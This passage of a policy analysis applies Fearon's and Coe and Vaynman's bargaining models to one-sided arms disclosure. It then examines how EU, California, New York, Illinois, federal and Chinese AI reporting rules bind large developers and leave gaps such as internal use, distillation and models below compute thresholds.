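In the tank example, the rival could tell the buyer how many tanks it has. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explained why states often cannot settle matters this way. Both sides lose something in a war, he reasoned, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stops them.

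In his simplest example, two states divide $100, and fighting would cost each of them $20. If each is certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no division can give both that much. Let p be the first state's estimate of its own chance of winning and r the second state's estimate of its own. A peaceful division exists as long as

(100p − 20) + (100r − 20) ≤ 100

which means that p + r can be as high as 1.4. Some shared overconfidence is harmless, because the costs of war leave room for it.

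Governments could remove the disagreement by sharing what they know, but they also want a good bargain. A weak state has reason to exaggerate its strength, and a strong one may hide its strength to protect its war plans. Each therefore discounts what the other announces. A register return helps only if its readers have some reason to believe it. They can partly check an importer's figure against its suppliers' returns, but they can't easily tell whether a producer has exaggerated its own.

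Fearon also built a model in which one state makes a demand and the other accepts it or fights. We can apply it to the tanks by assuming, crudely, that each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the tanks. The buyer would then have a 62.5% chance of winning against 60 tanks and a 41.7% chance against 140. Suppose the two states dispute territory worth 100, and war costs each side C.

If the buyer makes the demand, it can ask for 41.7 + C, which even a rival with 140 tanks would accept. It can also ask for 62.5 + C, which only a rival with 60 would accept. A rival with 140 would fight, leaving the buyer with 41.7 − C on average. The bold demand is therefore worth

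½ × (62.5 + C) + ½ × (41.7 − C) = 52.1

The buyer does better with the bold demand than with the safe one whenever C is below about 10.4, and the bold demand leads to war half the time. If the rival's stock were public, the buyer would demand the right amount and there would be no war.

If the rival makes the demand instead, it knows that the buyer has 100 tanks and can ask for exactly as much as the buyer would give up to avoid fighting. There is no war, but the buyer gets the worst deal it would accept. If the buyer's stock were secret too, the rival could start a war by asking for too much. A one-sided duty therefore keeps the rival from misjudging the buyer's strength, but the buyer can still misjudge the rival's. On this model, one-sided disclosure is safer than none, but the state that discloses loses bargaining power and so has a sensible reason to object.

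Fearon's example of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows one-sided knowledge in practice. Japan had good intelligence on Russian forces in Northeast Asia, but Russia knew little about how good the Japanese army had become. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Like the buyer in the earlier example, Russia was the exposed side and asked for too much because it did not know how strong Japan was.

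A register of weapons would probably not have prevented the Russo-Japanese War. The Russians had underestimated Japan's training and reforms, and they could not have learned about either from a count of guns. Japan also could not have explained how it expected to win, because doing so would have spoiled the plan.

Fearon's second cause of war is that neither side can bind itself to keep a bargain, which can lead to war even when both are fully informed. Let f be a state's chance of winning if it strikes first and d its chance if the other side does. With costs measured as a share of the prize, no peaceful division is stable if f − d exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. If those costs are 0.05 each, a first-strike advantage of more than 10 percentage points rules out a stable division. Fearon doubted that such advantages often cause wars on their own, and thought they mainly leave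 less room for a settlement. This gives drafters a reason to leave locations and readiness out of public returns, since both help an attacker far more than a yearly total does.

### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, even though limits would save them money, because the inspections needed to catch cheating may also reveal things that would help an enemy. Fear of secret cheating can't be the whole obstacle, the paper argues, since a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

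Their model has two states. A does the monitoring, and B might arm. In each period, A offers B a share of some disputed good, and B decides whether to accept, whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to try to arm. An attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B is open. Both sides multiply the value of anything that comes a period later by δ, a number below 1. B keeps an agreement not to arm only if

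δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

S is what the two states together save by keeping the agreement, which is the most A can offer B as a reward. The bracket is the chance that B loses this reward by cheating, either because A detects the attempt or because the new weapons appear. On the right, W is what B could expect from a war once it had the new weapons, and V is what it could expect if the agreement collapsed and it did not have them. The right side is therefore B's expected gain from one attempt, minus the cost of the attempt.

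Some invented numbers show what the condition demands. Let the disputed good be worth 1 per period and δ be 0.9, so that the whole future is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. An attempt to arm costs 0.1 and succeeds 10% of the time. War is worth 6 to B with the new weapons and 3 without them, and it is worth 5 to A as long as B has not acquired them. Without an agreement, B would keep trying to arm and A would put up with it. The attempts would cost 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.526 in all, so this is S. The condition becomes

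0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 0.526 ≥ −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 3

and τ has to be at least 0.29. If A's spies and satellites can detect 29% of failed attempts in each period, the two can agree without inspections. If they can't, B has to open up.

Opening up brings a second condition. Let X be what A could expect from a war against a B that is open to monitoring and has not acquired the new weapons. An agreement is possible only if

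1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − δ)

With the same numbers, an agreement is possible only if X, the value of war to A after inspections, is at most 6.81, compared with 5 without inspections. Above 6.47 the first condition also changes, because A would then punish cheating with war. If every inspection system good enough for A would push X above 6.81, no agreement is possible. If inspections leaked nothing useful, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however strong B's temptation to cheat.

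How much unrelated information an inspection reveals depends on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman compared a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Inspectors could check the first at a few large plants, but checking the second might require visits to many military bases, where they would also see a good deal besides nuclear work.

### Iraq, the British cupboard and the missile treaty

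Coe and Vaynman applied the model to Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, they argued that Saddam Hussein did this because he feared for his life and his government. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him in those years. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to a security office that had hidden the weapons programmes and guarded him. Most of the obstructed visits involved these places, and recordings of his meetings show officials discussing the danger.

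American leaders took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman concluded that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. The pattern of obstruction supports the claim about inspection, although Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to resist permanent inspection. The claim that there would have been no war is more doubtful, because a clean report would not have satisfied American leaders if they had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

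This evidence is about coups rather than air strikes. Coe and Vaynman raised the danger of military targeting when discussing the 2015 Iran deal, which opened Iran's civil nuclear plants to inspectors but gave them no easy access to its military bases. They argued that access to the bases could have shown the United States what to bomb in a later war.

Their account of the years between the world wars casts doubt on Lord Stanhope's 1935 claim that no state had reason to falsify a return where no limit applied. In 1932 the Admiralty had warned the Cabinet that some British stocks were dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A state can therefore want secrecy because it has too few weapons,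 and an honest return would have exposed the shortage even if no treaty limited them.

Naval treaties succeeded in the same period because governments could monitor battleship construction without inspecting the yards. The ships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. Aircraft were harder to monitor because factories could switch from civil to military models.

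The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that better design can ease the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive plants. It settled for the permanent monitoring of the factory at Votkinsk, where a sensor could identify a banned missile without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

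Coe and Vaynman noted that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. They chose the cases to vary in period and type of weapon. They used documents to infer what governments feared, and these are much fuller for Britain and the United States than for the Soviet Union.

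### Rival explanations

Some analysts think the main obstacle to arms control arises before monitoring becomes an issue. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that both sides must first be willing to make a deal. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) goes further, arguing that meaningful agreements are impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to overturn it. The 1987 missile treaty counts against a claim this strong, since the two superpowers had opposed aims and still destroyed a whole class of missiles. Coe and Vaynman's model also starts from a conflict of interest, in which each state wants more of the same good.

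A government may also want an agreement because it weakens the other side. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage as one of three aims states have pursued, along with disarmament and stability, and finds all three in the Nixon administration's approach to the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Coe and Vaynman replied that a state that wants superiority should still prefer to spend less to get it, so this motive alone doesn't explain why agreements are rare. It may explain one-sided disclosure better, because disclosing arms sales does a producer little harm but exposes its customers.

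Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when domestic upheaval makes a government harder to predict. States that used to trust each other then want a formal agreement with light monitoring, such as reports that each files about itself. Hostile states may also risk an agreement, but only with strict inspection. If she is right, a reporting duty without inspection suits states on fairly good terms, but not a buyer beside a hostile producer.

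### Extending the model to one open side

In Coe and Vaynman's main model, only B can arm in secret and only B is monitored. Their online appendix adds a version in which both states can arm and both can accept monitoring. Under a one-sided duty, both can arm in secret but only one is monitored. The extension below applies their reasoning to that case and is not one of their results.

Let the buyer be open and the producer closed, and suppose they want to agree that neither will add tanks. The agreement has to meet three conditions:

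- The producer must be able to detect cheating by the buyer often enough to deter it.
- The buyer must be able to detect cheating by the producer often enough, using only its own intelligence.
- The producer must not learn so much about the buyer that it would rather attack or outbuild it.

A one-sided duty helps with the first condition, does nothing for the second and makes the third harder to meet. Suppose each side has to detect 29% of the other's attempts, but the buyer's spies would catch only 10% of the producer's. The agreement then fails even if the buyer's reports are perfect. If the buyer has no arms industry, foreign suppliers' returns may already satisfy the first condition. Any further information a drafter requests is therefore more useful if it comes from the producer.

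The second condition is easier to meet for some weapons than for others. A buyer can watch a rival's shipyard from outside, so it might safely accept one-sided reporting on large warships. Counting missiles in a closed factory would be much harder.

A bare reporting duty, like the UN Register, sets no limit and offers no reward for restraint. The closest case in the original model is the one with no agreement, where B stays closed even though A knows that B is trying to arm. Coe and Vaynman pointed out that B's secrecy then serves only to preserve its advantage in a conflict, not to hide its arming. This reasoning implies that states would refuse to report, yet 124 of them filed returns for 2001. Many probably lost almost nothing by reporting, because they had no trade to report or their suppliers had already revealed it.

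Reciprocity matters for compliance too. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) cites a study by James Morrow of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. When one side broke the rules, the other almost always did the same, and Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare." A state gives up much less by filing a return in peacetime than by holding back in a war, so the finding applies only loosely to reporting. But a buyer whose rival has no duty to report cannot hold the rival to a bargain by threatening to stop reporting if the rival does not report.

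### What statistical evidence can show

Satellites offer a way to test whether greater visibility reduces conflict. Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, combined data on which countries had reconnaissance satellites with records of military disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they reported that satellite reconnaissance appears to have made the world more stable because it makes surprise attacks harder.

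This result supports the early-warning argument but is weaker evidence about registers. Unlike a trade return, a satellite image can show a tank wherever it was made and reveal an army moving towards a border. Satellite owners also tend to be rich and well armed, which could affect their disputes in other ways, so the result's reliability depends on how well the analysis separates these influences.

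Neither the satellite study nor Coe and Vaynman's set of cases isolates the effect of requiring only one side to disclose its weapons. The satellite study measures what states can observe without anyone's cooperation. The case studies mostly explain why agreements succeeded or failed, rather than testing whether exposure led to war or to more arms purchases.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in fighting is partly a matter of chance. A peaceful decade after a state begins to report, or a war soon afterwards, is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the duty to report. A researcher would need to study many pairs of states to estimate that effect.

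Comparing states that report with states that don't would be misleading, because governments may be more likely to report when relations are already good. Suppliers' reports partly avoid this problem, because they reveal some purchases by buyers that never report, and a buyer has less control over its supplier's decision to report than over its own. A researcher could therefore compare buyers whose suppliers began or stopped reporting, looking at their rivals' later arms orders and at disputes between the buyers and those rivals. A supplier might still stop reporting because of a crisis involving the buyer, so the researcher would need to check the reasons for each change.

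### Did exposed buyers start making their own arms?

The Greek delegate predicted in 1925 that small states would build arms factories to escape one-sided publicity. The treaty he was criticising never entered into force, so his prediction could not be tested under it. The UN Register allows a partial test because it has made arms imports public since the returns for 1992.

The strong form of the prediction, that publicity regularly pushes arms buyers into production, fails. Thailand still imported 98% of the major arms it acquired in 2016–20, about 25 years after the Register began, and Algeria, Nigeria and Sudan still had very limited arms industries in 2020. If the prediction were right, publicity should have had some visible effect on countries like these.

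But a voluntary register is a weak test of whether disclosure leads governments to produce arms at home. A government that dislikes publicity can stop filing returns. This hides less when suppliers report, but it costs nothing, while building an arms industry is expensive. A binding duty would remove that option, so it would give governments a stronger incentive to produce at home than the Register has.

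Some exposed buyers, including Iran and China, did expand their own production, but it is hard to establish why. The UN sanctions of 2010 gave Iran enough reason to make its own weapons, but it had stopped reporting years earlier, so it may also have wanted secrecy. Other governments want the jobs and technology an arms industry brings, or fear that a supplier will cut them off. Assembling Russian aircraft in India kept many of them out of both countries' returns, but this doesn't show that India did it to avoid disclosure.

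One way to separate these motives is to look at what a state publishes once its factories are running. Publishing their output would defeat the purpose of building them for secrecy, so a state that does publish it suggests another motive, such as escaping an embargo. Silence is less informative, since a state that built its factories for other reasons may also prefer to keep their output secret.

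Another test would use the gaps in the Register, which has no category for weapons such as the air-defence systems China buys from Russia. If publicity drives buyers to produce at home, the share of weapons made at home should have risen faster after 1992 for the types the Register covers than for those it leaves out. An embargo or a jobs policy would be more likely to affect both groups. The comparison would still have to allow for technical difficulty, since a state may keep importing air-defence systems because it cannot make them.

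## Reporting duties for large training runs: who is bound and who is not

Arms registers mostly expose buyers, but governments' reporting duties for large AI training runs fall on producers, the companies that train the models, and most heavily on the largest of them. The Greek delegate's complaint of 1925 therefore doesn't apply in its original form. The duties can still be one-sided, though, because they leave out government programmes, smaller developers and much of what a company does with a model before selling it.

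As of October 2026, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force, and laws in New York and Illinois will take effect on 1 January 2027. All four use a compute threshold to decide who is bound. Only the European law requires evidence about the training run itself.

### The European notification duty

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. If training one takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Commission's *Article 52* requires its provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that it will. According to *Recital 112*, an explanatory note in the act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the second trigger exists because developers allocate computing power in advance, so they can tell before training ends that a model will meet the threshold. The run of 10,000 chips described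 in the first section would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 29 days, but its managers would know this from the plan.

The notification must show that the model meets the condition, in practice with an estimate of its compute. The provider may also argue that the model, despite its size, poses no "systemic risk", the act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider has to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if the provider failed to report it, or if it falls below the threshold but meets other criteria.

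The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, but it doesn't have to publish the notifications. The public may therefore learn that a model is on the list but not how large its training run was.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. The European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, as it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

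### California, New York and Illinois

California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025), it binds "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

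Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, giving the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments to the report, and must publish and follow a safety framework. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

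Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. All frontier developers must tell the office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request.

Developers don't have to state in any of these documents how much compute they used. A reader can infer that a reported model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but not whether it took slightly more or ten times as much.

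New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), replaces most of the original text with California's wording. It also shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and adds a registration duty. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years.

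The statement covers the company's names, offices, contacts and owners. A privately held developer must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more or has held one in the past five years. A publicly traded developer lists only owners of 50% or more, but US securities law already makes the large shareholders of listed companies public, which narrows the difference. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish the list of registered developers. The office may also require further information by regulation, so it could make developers report training compute without a new law.

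The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted in July 2026, contains similar duties but adds an annual independent audit from 2028. The auditor may see unredacted documents and checks whether a large developer has done what the law requires, including following its own safety framework. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

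An audit of this kind tests whether a company's declarations are correct. It does little to find a company that trained a model above the threshold and never declared itself, much as the inspectors at Tuwaitha could account for Iraq's declared fuel and still miss its secret programme. Information about an undeclared model is most likely to come from an employee, and California's law protects safety staff who report violations to the Attorney General.

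California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. Illinois can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and New York has the same limits as Illinois. These penalties apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million has to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but none of the three laws sets a comparable fine for failing to do so.

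The earlier test for false returns shows that such fines can do little to deter a large company. Suppose a developer with revenue of $20 billion gains $10 million by misreporting a risk. If the only penalty is a $1 million fine, lying pays unless the chance of detection is above 91%. If the fine is 3% of revenue, or $600 million, a detection chance of about 1.6% is enough to deter it. In practice, a developer caught lying would also lose customers and face lawsuits, so the state fines are only part of the deterrent.

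### Federal and Chinese rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closest to requiring full reports on training runs. It used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the federal government about current and planned training of models using more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies also had to report who held the model weights, how they protected them, and how the models performed in safety tests.

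Separately, any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report the cluster's location and total computing power. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a model became reportable, or 29 days if training used 40% of the cluster's capacity.

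This second duty worked like a report on holdings, because it covered computing power however the owner had obtained it. The government could also have compared these reports with the reports on training. A company that declared a huge cluster but no training runs would have had to explain what the cluster was for.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. American companies and individuals would have had to notify the department every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any work on a large enough cluster, that was under way or planned within six months. The department never issued a final rule. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and no federal duty to report training runs has replaced it.

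The state laws may also face federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not repeal those laws. The firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard for now, since developers of the most advanced models operate in all of them.

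China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, have no compute threshold. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The rules don't cover research or internal use that involves no service to the public, so a Chinese company or ministry could do a very large training run without having to report it under these rules.

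### Who falls outside

The table shows how each law treats six kinds of developer or activity.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military and national-security work | Outside if exclusively for these purposes | Outside where the law strictly conflicts with a federal contract | No general exemption for contractors | No general exemption for contractors |
| Government laboratories | Bound if they place a model on the market | Unclear, because the law does not define "person" | Outside | Outside |
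| Models at or below the compute threshold | No duty to notify at 10²⁵ or less, but the Commission can designate them | Outside at 10²⁶ or less | Outside at 10²⁶ or less | Outside at 10²⁶ or less |
| Developers with revenue of $500 million or less | No revenue test | Basic reports and incidents only | Basic reports and incidents only | Basic reports and incidents only |
| Models used only internally | Mostly outside | No release report; large developers send confidential risk summaries | No release report; large developers send confidential risk summaries | No release report; large developers send confidential risk summaries |
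| Foreign developers that do not sell there | Outside | No territorial rule in the text | Outside unless they develop or operate the model in the state | Need not register unless they develop or operate the model in the state |

The European military exemption, as worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, covers "AI systems" used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, but the duty to notify applies to models. A company that sells one model to both a defence ministry and the public therefore still has to notify the Commission. A developer that made a model only for the ministry would probably not have to notify, because it might never place the model on the market and because the act also leaves national security to the member states. The boundary may be hard to draw, since Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, notes that national security is difficult to separate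 from public security in practice.

The American laws do not count lawful federal government activity as a catastrophic risk. If a developer judges that the armed forces' lawful use of its model could cause mass casualties, it need not include that risk in its summaries. California's contract clause goes further, because it would let a federal agency override the state's reporting duties by writing strictly conflicting secrecy terms into a contract.

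New York and Illinois exclude government laboratories through their definition of a "person", which ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". But private contractors run many of the US government's research laboratories. The definition would cover the contractors, though a state might have trouble enforcing its law against work done for the federal government. New York also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium, and accredited universities in the state when they do academic research.

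The EU, by contrast, includes public authorities and agencies in its definition of a provider, which is reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52*. But a public laboratory that trains a model and keeps it for research does not place it on the market, so this difference would matter only if the laboratory released the model.

The revenue test can miss a developer with a lot of money and few customers. Suppose a new company raises $2 billion from investors, spends $300 million on computing and has sales of $50 million. It would not have to provide a safety framework or summaries of internal risk. New York's original text would have covered the company, because it counted spending on compute. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives the original test as more than $100 million spent on training frontier models. Revenue is easier to verify from a company's accounts, but compute spending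 is a better guide to what the company can build.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53* records that legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet objections. They also dropped independent audits and excluded models below the compute threshold.

Internal use is the largest gap for a reader who wants to know what the leading companies can do. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. Under the state laws, a developer can use a model internally indefinitely without publishing a release report, because "deploy" means making the model available to a third party for a purpose other than mainly developing or evaluating it. The confidential summaries fill part of the gap, but they cover "any assessment" of internal risk, so a developer that makes fewer assessments has less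 to summarise. Its published framework must still describe how it assesses that risk.

Under the EU's AI Act, the notification duty can begin before training ends, but the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development before they reach the market. An explanatory note to the act also says that the obligations do not apply to a company's own model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that intends to sell its model would therefore be wise to notify during training, while one that intends to keep it in-house has a good argument for not notifying at all.

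### How a capable model can stay below the threshold

Regulators who set a compute threshold assume that models trained with more computation are more capable. This roughly holds among models trained in the same way at the same time. It becomes less reliable as methods improve, because developers can reach a given capability with less computation. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. If that pace continued, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 27 months, with a range of 17 to 47.

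DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed in 2025 how far below the thresholds a leading model could be. It reported that its model V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so the run comes to

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had built from V3. The company reported scores in mathematics and programming comparable to those of OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models then available. R1 would not have met either threshold, although the Commission could have designated it on other grounds.

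R1 also shows how much a developer can gain from *post-training*, further training after the main run. In September 2025 DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for V3's main training run. Both figures are the company's own and leave out research and failed experiments. The state laws count post-training towards the 10²⁶-operation threshold, but if 5% more spending can turn an ordinary model into a leading one, counting post-training pushes few models over the threshold.

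Some gains in capability need no further training. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, and 87.5% when the testers let it use about 172 times as much computation to work out its answers. None of the four laws counts computation that users spend running a finished model, so the same model could become considerably more capable without getting closer to a threshold.

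A developer can also save computation by *distillation*, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, another Chinese company, on answers from its larger model R1. It reported that the distilled model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition test, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini.

Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a rival trains a student model on the large model's answers. The student has 30 billion parameters and learns from 10 trillion tokens, so its training takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, far below every threshold. The first company has to publish its risk assessments and report incidents, but the rival doesn't, even if the student is nearly as capable in the areas that worry regulators.

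The version of New York's RAISE Act signed in December 2025 also covered models made by distillation if their compute cost more than $5 million, as the National Law Review noted. The 2026 amendment removed that provision when it adopted California's definition. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a smaller variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger one it came from did, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The smaller model is therefore subject to the basic duties for general-purpose models, but that status alone doesn't make it subject to the notification duty at 10²⁵.

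Distillation resembles the licensed production that is missing from arms-trade returns. In both cases a party obtains much of what someone else developed and finishes the work at home, where the reporting duty doesn't apply. A government that licenses a tank factory knows about it and could report the kits it ships, but a company may not know that someone has distilled its model through ordinary customer accounts, and so may have nothing to report.

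Open weights, which anyone can download, raise a similar problem. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model becomes responsible as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP of additional training. R1's post-training cost about a twentieth as much as training its base model. If compute was proportional to cost, a company could do similar post-training on an open model and stay far below the threshold.

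Each of these gaps leaves the reporting burden on developers that work at the largest scale and spares those that follow them at lower cost. A follower may also be more willing to release the weights, after which nobody can withdraw the model.

Lawmakers can lower a threshold to cover followers, but this also brings in more developers whose models pose little risk. The Commission can change its threshold without new primary legislation and can designate individual models. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can change them. Under the law, the department should prefer definitions that outsiders can verify. Training compute is hard for outsiders to verify because the developer usually has the only complete record, whereas anyone with access to a released model can test what it does.

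### The case for binding the largest developers

The main argument for placing heavier duties on some developers is that their models pose greater risks. In its findings, California's legislature sought to address serious risks from "the very most advanced" systems without "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. If a new capability for cyberattacks appears first in the largest models, reports from a few developers would give governments most of the warning they need.

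Compliance also takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If writing a framework, assessing risks and filing reports cost $2 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4% of it on compliance, while one with $10 million would spend 20%. A duty on every company could drive out small firms and leave the market to the companies that most worry regulators.

The Chemical Weapons Convention likewise requires more of countries with large chemical industries, so the duties grow with the capacity to do harm. But every member, however small its industry, must declare any chemical weapons it has. Under the state AI laws, a developer whose training runs stay below 10²⁶ operations doesn't have to declare anything, even if its model can help someone make a weapon. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks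 in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

A company that reports to its own government also gives up less than a state that reports to its neighbours. Sweden's delegate in 1925 feared that rivals would read his country's returns. A confidential summary of internal risks goes to a state agency, which has no competing model and must protect the company's secrets. California's release reports are public, but a rival can learn far more by using the released model than by reading which languages it supports, whereas Sweden's rivals could not pay to try out its guns.

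### The case against

The complaint about arms that countries made for their own use fits the AI laws best. The 1925 convention required a report on a destroyer built for Greece but not on an identical ship for the Royal Navy. Under the state laws, a developer must publish a report on a model it releases but not on a stronger one it keeps for its own researchers. The comparison is imperfect, because Britain never had to report its own ships, while a large AI developer must send the state confidential summaries of internal risk. Those summaries could become a real report on internal models if they also had to name each model and give its training compute.

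Another objection is that none of the American laws requires a report if an intelligence agency secretly trains a frontier model in its own laboratory. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly leaves the weapon states' military stocks out of inspection, but the American exemption comes from domestic law. A government doesn't need a reporting law to learn about its own programmes, but without one the public, the legislature and other countries may remain uninformed. A US state law could do little for any of them, since a state cannot readily inspect federal laboratories. Only the federal government or an international agreement could extend the duty to these programmes.

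Critics can also argue that thresholds encourage developers to stay just below them. A navy could keep a 400-tonne boat out of the UN Register by arming it only with guns, and a developer could plan a run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations. The incentive is probably weak for the leading companies, because a larger training run may be worth billions of dollars to them and even a $2 million compliance cost would be trivial in comparison. The incentive is stronger for a company near 10²⁵ in Europe, where the further duties cost more relative to the size of the business. Unlike a 400-tonne boat, which has room for only so many guns, a run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations produces a more capable model as methods improve. Developers can therefore end up below the threshold without trying to avoid it.

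The objection with the most political force is that companies in California publish their risk assessments while foreign rivals may publish nothing. Romania made much the same point in 1925, when it asked not to disclose its arms purchases while Soviet Russia kept its purchases secret. The conference exempted Russia's neighbours, and an American developer could ask for a similar exemption until Chinese developers report on equal terms.

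Romania had a stronger case than such a developer would have. Russia would have learned from a return how many guns Romania had bought, and could have used that number in planning a war. California's reports contain no compute figures, weights or training methods, and developers can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger national security. The California and New York legislatures both found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The reports may still help a rival indirectly, for instance by showing which dangerous capabilities a new model has and how soon the rival might expect to match them.

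The balance would change if a state began to require compute figures. Public reports on the size of each training run would let a foreign government see how fast American developers were scaling up without disclosing anything itself. Confidential reports would give regulators the same figures and expose much less, provided the agency could keep them secret. Executive Order 14110 required confidential reports on both training runs and clusters. A state that wanted to revive those requirements would need to give its agency the staff and security to protect the reports, because a list of the largest clusters and their locations would be worth stealing.

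## Reporting duties for exports of AI chips, computing power and model weights

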